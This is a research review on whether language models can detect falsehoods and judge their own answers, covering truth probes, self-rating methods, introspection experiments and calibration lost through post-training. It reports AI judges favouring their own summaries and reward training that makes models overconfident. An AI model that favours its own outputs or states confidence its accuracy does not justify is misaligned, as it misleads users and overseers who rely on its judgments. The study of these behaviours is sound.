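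A mismatched pair leaves a longer vector than a matched one, but the vector's direction varies by country. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe can separate all the true pairs from all the false ones before normalisation, a standard step that rescales every vector to the same length. The separation appears only after that step.

Suppose, for example, that all four strengths are 1. The vector at the first attribute also contains one unit for the token itself and one unit that marks its position. Attention averages over two tokens, which halves each of the leftovers. The squared length is then 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one, because the four leftovers each add a quarter. Dividing by the length changes the position marker from 1 in both cases to 0.71 for the true pair and 0.58 for the false one, so a probe can separate them with a threshold on this one number.

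The same rescaling changes the model's next prediction. After a true pair, the correct attribute for the second subject stands out more from the alternatives. After a false pair, that attribute scores only as high as the correct attribute for the first subject, and the model spreads its probability more widely, which is the right response in this world.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a fuller version, with learned vectors and learned attention, on 512 subjects with 99% of the sequences true. It learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted a correct second attribute even after a false first pair. A linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting correct attributes after false ones. This order makes sense because a model can't detect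 that "France Rome" is wrong before it has learned France's capital. The second phase came later when 99.9% of the sequences were true, and it never came when all of them were. In the simpler version with fixed attention, however, the separation appeared even without false sequences, as a side effect of learning the facts.

### From the artificial world to trained language models

Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues paired true statements with true ones and false statements with false ones, but they trained each model on one kind of fact, such as where people work. Their results therefore don't show whether a model would develop one truth direction for many kinds of fact.

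Ravfogel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a real model, Llama 3 8B, by asking it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct language was about 4.6 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear probe on the middle and late layers separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the activations towards the average for true statements, the correct language generally became more probable, even after false statements. These results fit the hypothesis, but older models may have behaved differently. In 2022, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of their prompts, and most models did about as well as without them. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect as wrong ones.

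The researchers also tested snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in training. At step 3,000 it completed 24% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding statements were true had an AUROC of 0.59. These figures rose to 82% and 0.80 by step 80,000, and to 88% and 0.83 by the end of training. Recall and the truth signal grew together, with a much smaller gap than in the artificial world. The separation between true and false statements built up gradually over many layers, and there was no evidence that normalisation created it. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible route and expect large models to use others. The incentive to detect falsehoods may carry over to real models better than the circuit does.

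Their definition of truth is another limitation. In the artificial world, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in training. A model that learned from real text in this way would count a popular misconception as true. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements. This is a serious weakness for self-checking, because a model that has learned a common mistake may give it as an answer and then approve it.

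### Where truth probes fail

Levinstein and Herrmann found the best-known failure when they tested probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a probe may detect close association instead of truth. Because "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, the probe would accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

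Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that whether a truth probe works on negated statements also depends on the layer. They trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and tested them on the negations. Between layers 4 and 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes ranked false negations above true ones almost every time, but in the middle layers the probes worked well. An earlier study by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had concluded that models represent truth along two directions, one of which reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction dominates in early layers and then fades, and that the earlier study had examined a layer about halfway through this change.

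Probes could also rely on wording that happens to differ between true and false statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this with classifiers given only the words. A classifier trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish translations, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 96% and 99% on the same transfer. Wording alone can't explain the probes' scores, though the comparison does not rule out a subtler substitute for truth, such as common belief.

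A truth direction can also keep working after further training. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a direction once, on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations, along with their negations. In 15 versions of the model, it separated new true and false statements with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. But with a threshold that accepted only 1% of false statements, it typically accepted only half of the true ones.

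Results are worse when the model has to calculate. Poulis and colleagues used equations with up to three operations, and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. The truth signal appeared in later layers than for simple facts, and probes transferred much less well between tasks. This weakens the case for a single truth signal that supports all checking, since a model has everything it needs to find a mistake in arithmetic. It may detect wrong sums in some other way. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise reports that the directions for the correctness of models' own answers are nearly unrelated across tasks.

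Probes are also less reliable near the limits of what a model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, found that a single direction missed more of the truth signal when the model could produce fewer of the facts itself. Another problem is that a probe limited to "true" and "false" must assign one of them even when neither applies. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such probes often labeled statements true or false with high confidence when they were neither, while probes with a third option did much better. A model that checks its own answers will often be dealing with facts it has half learned, so these failures matter more than high accuracy on well-known facts, such as the locations of famous cities.

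### Signals that do not reach the answer

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. As *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) puts it, "Linear probing establishes accessibility, not use." To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers can alter the activations along it and see whether the output changes, as earlier researchers did with the Othello boards.

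Marks and Tegmark did this while Llama 2 13B judged Spanish translations. Adding the direction they had found from statements about cities and their negations moved the model's verdicts on false statements 85% of the way to its verdicts on true ones. The direction from the probable and improbable passages moved them 70% of the way, even though it separated true statements from false ones poorly. They could not explain why. Their result makes it risky to conclude from steering alone that a model was using a representation of truth.

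*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with models' answers in six open base models and their post-trained versions. When the task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text, probes separated the two kinds well but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. For true and false statements, with and without negation, probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model. Several base models still answered poorly, but post-training fixed their answers.

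Laubrock exchanged activations between versions of the same model to locate the repair. From the middle layers onwards, the repair was in the positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. The representation of the statement also contributed in earlier layers, strongly in one of the four models traced. For the most part, these base models had already learned to tell true statements from false ones, and post-training taught them to use that distinction when asked.

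## Can a model rate its own answers without being trained to?

Several of the base models that Laubrock tested gave poor verdicts on true and false statements, although probes could recover from their activations whether a statement was true. Kadavath and colleagues had found in 2022 that base models can give useful verdicts, even on their own answers, if the question has the right format and the prompt includes examples. Their four models had 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, and each was trained on 850 billion tokens, about 10% of them code.

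### Finding a format that works

The researchers started with multiple-choice questions written by other people. They labelled the options with letters and compared the probability a model gave to each letter with how often that option was right. Without the letters, a model would split its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of either wording would not measure its confidence that the answer is Washington. With lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, including questions designed to invite misconceptions. Calibration usually improved with model size, and also when the prompt contained five solved examples.

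A model can do well on multiple-choice questions by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is correct. George Washington, for example, is an easy choice when the alternatives are Barack Obama and Michael Jackson. But "none of the above" is right only if every other option is wrong, so a model has to reject each one separately. Kadavath and colleagues therefore replaced the last option with "none of the above" on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse, because even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it 20 examples did not help.

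That can't be the whole explanation, because the models did much better on a True/False version that also required them to judge one answer at a time. For each question, the researchers took the right answer and a random wrong one, and asked the models about each in a separate prompt. The largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. The worse results on the other version may simply have come from a bias against the phrase "none of the above".

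### Judging its own answers

The P(True) experiments applied the True/False question to the models' own answers. The tasks were trivia, filling in the last word of a passage, arithmetic, grade-school word problems (GSM8k) and short Python programs. The models answered at temperature 1, meaning they picked each token at random according to their own probabilities.

With a fixed prompt of six worked examples, the largest model gave noticeably higher ratings to right answers than to wrong ones, but the ratings were poorly calibrated. Most were close to 50%, and almost every arithmetic answer got more than 50%, whether right or wrong. Kadavath and colleagues call this setup zero-shot because none of the examples came from the test. When they used 20 examples from the test instead, calibration improved considerably but AUROC changed much less. A model can use labelled examples to estimate roughly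 how often answers to such questions are right, then raise or lower all its ratings to match, without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The ratings also improved when the model saw five of its own answers before judging one of them. Asked to name the third president of the United States, for example, it might answer James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and then judge "James Monroe" with all five in view. Seeing the five answers helped a lot on short-answer tasks and less on word problems and programs. One likely reason is that the model can see which short answer comes up most often, and frequent answers tend to be right. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so counting them reveals little. The improvement may therefore come as much from counting repeated answers as from checking whether an answer is right.

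How much a model's answers to the same question vary can help show whether it knows the right one, even if the model doesn't rate them. On trivia, the largest model's answers varied less when it knew the right one. On programming tasks, this signal got weaker as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct solutions.

Answers that the models rated above 50% were more accurate than their answers in general, and this gap widened as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. The models' Brier scores are harder to compare across sizes because the small models got nearly every program and word problem wrong. A model that is nearly always wrong can get an excellent Brier score by rating every answer close to zero.

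The models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging options written by people. A model tends to write answers to which it assigns a high probability, so it usually rates its own mistakes as plausible, whereas a random wrong option may be absurd. Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers from models of the other sizes. Larger models were better judges, and smaller models' answers were easier to judge, whatever the size of the judge. An answer can therefore be hard to judge even for a model that did not write it, probably because larger models make more plausible mistakes than smaller ones do.

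### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a model to estimate, before it answered a question, how likely it was to be right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". Unlike P(True), this estimate required training. They had the model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label from the question.

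The table gives the results for the largest model, first after training on trivia only and then after training on trivia, arithmetic, Python functions and word completion. Neither version was trained on the word problems. For the AUROC, a question counts as known if the model answers it correctly more than half the time.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
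|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |
| Word completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |

Training on trivia alone transferred only partly to other tasks. The model ranked questions better than chance on every other task, but on three of the four it did much worse than after broader training. Its probabilities transferred even less well. On word completion, its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time, because it gave low ratings to nearly every passage, including many it could complete.

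The arithmetic result looks like the strongest case of transfer and may also be the easiest to explain, because a model could rank the problems well using only the length of the numbers. The problems ranged from 4 + 9 to 622 × 363 − 596.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training had used questions without supporting material. The largest model gave itself an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On word problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than hints that led to a wrong answer, though the wrong hints still fooled the model to some extent. Hints from other problems lowered P(IK).

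### Predicting a judge's score

Many requests, such as a plea for help with a crashing program, have no answer key. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested whether base models can predict how another model will rate their replies to such requests. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote a reply and scored it from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, then scored the same reply. The measure of agreement was

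$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

where MAE is the average gap between the model's scores and the judge's. With a few examples in the prompt and no training for the task, the model reached between 0.50 and 0.70 on four sets of requests. A value of 0.63, its result on one of them, corresponds to a gap of nearly two points per score.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability is largely present before training, because these results are well above random guessing. But random guessing is a weak baseline. If the judge's scores were spread evenly over the scale, guessing 5 every time would give an average gap of 2.5 and an agreement of about 0.52. Qwen did about the same on two of the four sets, with 0.52 and 0.50. The judge's scores were mostly in the middle of the scale, so a constant guess could do even better. Llama-3-8B-Base, an older model, reached only 0.37 to 0.58.

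The researchers then trained Qwen in 15 rounds, each with two steps. First, reinforcement learning rewarded it for good replies and for accurately predicting the judge's scores. Then fine-tuning taught it the judge's actual scores, without directly training the replies. Agreement rose to between 0.61 and 0.75. The training used only 160 different requests, which Zhang and colleagues take as further evidence that it brought out an existing ability instead of teaching a new one. However, the model wrote eight replies to each request in every round, so the judge could have scored as many as 19,200 replies.

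The judge's scores can also be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rescored the replies as a check, but they could share GPT-5.4's errors, and the study did not measure agreement with people. Complexity and verbosity have little to do with whether a reply is correct, so a model can predict those scores well without detecting any mistakes. Before training, Qwen could also be badly wrong about its own correctness. It wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle, a design with the magazine behind the trigger, and gave itself 8 for correctness, while the judge gave it 1.

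### Self-knowledge or knowledge of what is hard?

A model could predict its own success from a general sense of which questions are hard, just as a teacher can guess that a student she has never met is more likely to know the capital of France than the capital of Burkina Faso. To separate this from self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) in two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. They looked at 650 trivia questions that only model A could answer and 826 that only model B could answer.

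Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only it could answer and 40.8% on those only B could answer. Model B's averages were 47.7% on the questions only it could answer and 40.9% on those only A could. General difficulty can't explain both results, because each model rated a different set of questions higher. But the differences are only about six percentage points. In a second test, the researchers trained each model to predict both its own success and the other's. B was better than A at predicting B's success (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the two were equally good at predicting A's.

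Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage in two larger post-trained models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Given only the question, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This similarity is weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well. When the models were also given the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

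Xiao and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on records of which answers from eight models were right. Its AUROC on exam questions was 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own confidence ratings. The comparison is uneven because Llama had no training for this task, but it shows that a different model can be a good judge of a model's answers.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. Using three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether that model, or another, would answer a question correctly. On full test sets, a model's own activations usually predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A signal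 that predicts one model's success therefore also predicts the others', which could hide any private knowledge a model has about its own correctness.

Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. A model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. This makes sense if models differ in which facts they have memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem is mostly visible in the problem itself. Consistent with this, the factual advantage grew from earlier to later layers, as it would if the model were gradually retrieving a memory.

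The 2022 and 2026 results are consistent. Most of what a model appears to know about its own abilities is general knowledge of what is hard, but on factual questions a small part is private to the model. The 2026 evidence comes from probes, so it does not show that a model uses this private knowledge when asked for its confidence.

### Predicting and recognising its own output

A model might have better access to its own behaviour than to the correctness of its answers, because behaviour does not depend on facts about the world. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own unwritten replies, such as the second character or whether the reply would be an even number. The models had to answer without first writing the reply or any reasoning.

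Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of task. They also trained other models on the same examples to see whether those models could learn to predict it equally well. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More training data did not close the gap.

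The self-trained models also had some information about how likely each reply was. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter of its answer with 70% probability. On such a task, training Llama on its single most likely reply to each prompt reduced its average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. After the equivalent training, GPT-4o's average error in predicting Llama's probabilities was 21.3 points.

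Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by simulation, working out internally what it would say and then computing the property. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Simulation would also let a model estimate its confidence before answering, though not tell whether a confident answer is true.

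*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the main objection to such comparisons, which is that one model may predict another badly because the two differ in their training or design. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so neither is simply the better predictor, but each may still be poorly suited to imitating the other. Llama also had no advantage on a question closer to self-checking. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

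A model's ability to recognise its own writing can make it a worse judge. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. Each model tended to favour its own summaries over those by people and the other models. GPT-4 could pick out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. Across fine-tuned versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

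This correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. A model could both favour and recognise a summary because it reads like probable text. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels that identified the source of each summary. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then each favoured the summary labelled as its own, even though another model had written it. On the other set, the labels made no clear difference. The order of the summaries also had a large effect. When the two summaries changed places, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time and Llama 2 89%.

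A text can have more than one good summary, so a model can prefer its own style without accepting a false statement. Whether models also tend to accept their own wrong solutions depends partly on how good they are at solving problems.

### Detecting a planted concept

The experiments described so far compare a model's reports with its behaviour, but Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, compared reports with activations that he had altered. To get a vector for a concept, he recorded a Claude model's activations in response to a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

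A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injected vectors did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. Base models often reported injections that had not happened, and none had a success rate higher than its false-alarm rate.

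Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model recognises its own answers. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. But when he also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intended. The model therefore seems to have used its earlier activations, and not just the text, to decide whether the word was its own.

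Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass the injection test by noticing that something is unusual, without detecting that anyone has altered its activations. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were not altered. They could not test Lindsey's Claude model, but Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B gave results similar to Claude's on the original test. Both also reported injected thoughts in many of the new trials. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from altered activations.

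*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own internal states as such. They point out that a simple rule could report tampering whenever some activation passed a threshold. Under the broader definition, such a rule might count as introspection.

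Noticing an injection and naming it also appear to be separate abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced them to largely different mechanisms in open models. It found that base models lacked the circuit for detection, and that suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests improved detection by 53%. Post-training therefore seems to create the ability to detect injections but also to hide part of it.

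Rating an answer probably does not depend on the ability Lindsey tested. Kadavath and colleagues got useful ratings from base models, the kind that failed Lindsey's test. P(True) also presents the answer as ordinary text in a new prompt, so the model cannot look back at its activations from when it wrote the answer and has to judge the text much as it would judge someone else's.

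## Why is a base model's confidence accurate, and why does further training disturb it?

A model's confidence also shows in how consistently it answers a question, even if nobody asks it for a rating. If it gives the same answer 45 times out of 50, it strongly favours that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple reported in November 2025 that this kind of confidence closely matches accuracy in base models, and they proposed an explanation of how next-token prediction produces the match.

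### Confidence by counting answers

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.

| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 4 |
| "It's Paris" | 3 |
| "Rome" | 2 |
| "It's Rome" | 1 |

No single wording makes up more than 40% of the answers, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. When the answers are grouped by meaning, seven are Paris and three are Rome. Nakkiran and colleagues treat the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the answers, here 70%, as the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is about 70%.

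Grouping the answers requires tools outside the model. For most mathematics answers, a program extracted the final result. For other questions, a second language model shortened each answer and decided which ones had the same meaning.

### Why poor calibration raises the loss

Recall the model that is 70% confident on questions with two possible answers but right on only 60% of them. Its average loss per question is

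$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.214 + 0.482 = 0.696$$

If the model lowers its confidence to 60%, the loss becomes

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673$$

Correcting this overconfidence reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The model only has to be less confident whenever it would have been 70% confident, which doesn't require learning new facts or working out which of its answers are wrong. The reduction falls quickly as the error shrinks. It is only about 0.0002 nats when the model is overconfident by one percentage point instead of ten, so training puts little pressure on small errors.

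Nakkiran and colleagues proved a general version of this. They considered corrections that multiply the probability of every answer in the largest group by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to 1. The factor can depend on the model's confidence but not on whether the answer is right. In the example it is 9/14, because 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.45, and 0.45 is 60% of 0.45 + 0.30. By their theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such correction would lower its average loss on them. They call the second condition local loss optimality. It is much weaker than being the best possible predictor, because the model only has to do at least as well as adjusted versions of itself.

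### Predicting the answer before writing it

The theorem does not show that training removes these errors. One difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time, so it can't lower the probability of the answer "Paris" directly. In the example, an answer that opens with "It's" could name either city. To bring the total for "Paris" from 70% to 60%, the model has to lower the chance of opening with "Paris" from 40% to 34%, raise "Rome" from 20% to 27%, and lower "It's" from 40% to 39%. After "It's", it also has to lower the chance of "Paris" coming next from 75% to 66%.

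To make these adjustments, the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. It does not need to know which answer is correct. The full explanation therefore has three steps, and only the last has a complete proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own spread of answers, it can easily learn the corrections | Conjectured. A proof shows that a small circuit could compute the corrections from such predictions, but not that training would find it |
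| Pretraining leaves no easily learned correction that would lower the loss | Assumed. Earlier researchers proved a related result for idealised training |
| If no such correction would lower the loss, the model is calibrated | Proved |

The middle assumption is plausible for language models because developers watch the loss on text held back from training and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often care more about accuracy and keep training even as the loss on held-back images rises. Nakkiran and colleagues think this difference is why some image classifiers are badly overconfident, while all the base language models they tested were well calibrated when answering directly.

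The theory also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, because confidently repeating a popular mistake is the best way to predict text that contains it.

### Three predictions and a probe

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They tested the models on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA). Each model saw five examples and then answered every question 50 times. It answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, with a chain of thought.

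They predicted that base models would be calibrated when answering directly, and nearly all were, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. By contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that calibration usually improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options.

The second prediction was that post-training could break calibration, because the proof depends on the loss used in pretraining. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident. In the most informative comparison, the base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example responses with the pretraining loss were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference tuning.

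Nakkiran and colleagues also expected chain of thought to interfere with calibration, since a model that needs to reason usually can't predict its final answer in advance. On mathematics, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, the model's confidence is only 60%, even though its most common answer is right. This happened so often on the word problems that the most common answer was almost always correct. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on the harder mathematics. The theory explains why calibration can fail when models reason first, but it doesn't predict whether they will be overconfident or underconfident.

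To test the explanation more directly, the researchers measured how well models could predict their own answers on GSM8K. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the three answer styles, for a total of 15 cases. In each case they trained a small adapter, a set of extra parameters added to the model, to produce the model's final answers straight from the question. For the chain-of-thought cases, this meant predicting the answer the model would reach by reasoning, without generating the reasoning. The training used the model's own answers, right or wrong, and no answer key.

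Models were well calibrated when the adapter closely matched their spread of answers. Both the match and the calibration were poor when models used chain-of-thought reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one family of models and one set of questions. Much of the pattern also comes from comparing answers given with and without reasoning, and reasoning could affect calibration for other reasons.

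### What post-training does to confidence

Researchers noticed that post-training harms calibration well before there was a theory of why. In a brief experiment in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback was very poorly calibrated, and that a single change of temperature largely fixed this. Applying a temperature T means raising every probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling them to sum to 1, so values above 1 make a model less certain without changing how it ranks the answers. They used T = 2.5, which turns a 95% to 5% split into about 76% to 24%. The same setting worked on three different tests, so the training seems mostly to have exaggerated the model's confidence while leaving the underlying information in place. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature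 change could not repair.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known with two graphs of confidence against accuracy on some of the MMLU exam questions. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match significantly worse.

The same pattern appears in newer open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU. It also separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which marks text as coming from the user or the assistant. The table gives the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions with similar confidence, so zero means perfect calibration.

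| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Most of the increase came from post-training. The chat format also raised confidence when the researchers asked models to rate answers. They showed each model the same answer either as its own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, P(True) was about 16 percentage points higher, and calibration was worse, when the answer appeared as the model's own reply. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

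The two-answer example shows why rewards have this effect. Suppose again that the favoured answer is right on 60% of the questions and that the model can't tell which ones. If it gives the favoured answer with probability q, and each right answer earns a reward of 1, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The reward is 0.52 at q = 60%, 0.54 at 70% and 0.60 at 100%, so the model gets the highest reward by always giving the favoured answer. Lowering q from 70% to 60% would improve the prediction loss but reduce the reward.

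Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make a similar argument for RLVR, but they overstate it by claiming that the best strategy puts all its probability on a single response. A mixture of several correct responses would earn the same reward, though if those responses share one final answer, the model's semantic confidence in it is still 100%. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a standard RLVR method, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bands where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so this increase added to any miscalibration from that earlier training.

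Commercial models also show large errors on the sampling measure. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested models from five companies with 50 answers per question. On SimpleQA, the largest group contained 83.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers on average but was right on only 48.2% of questions. Across the five models, the calibration error on SimpleQA ranged from 0.18 to 0.52. Using the same answers to choose the largest group and measure its share exaggerates confidence slightly, but using separate answers lowered the error by no more than 0.02. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the error, because Nakkiran's base models were mostly well calibrated on SimpleQA. But people outside the companies don't have the commercial models' base versions, so they can't measure how much of the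 error post-training caused.

The confidence a model states in words can be quite different. On SimpleQA, Opus 4.6's stated percentages had a calibration error of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for its sampled answers. On the multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), it consistently stated less confidence than its accuracy justified. Some other models are overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated.

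### Training that restores calibration

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) refined the temperature fix in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. They found that preference training distorts confidence by different amounts in different places, so their method predicts a separate temperature for each token. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for labelled answers by adjusting a post-trained model's temperature to bring its confidence closer to that of its base version. The two models sometimes prefer different answers, and matching their confidence on every question where they do can push the temperature so high that the post-trained model becomes underconfident. SupportCal therefore gives these questions less weight when other pretrained models do not support the base model's answer.

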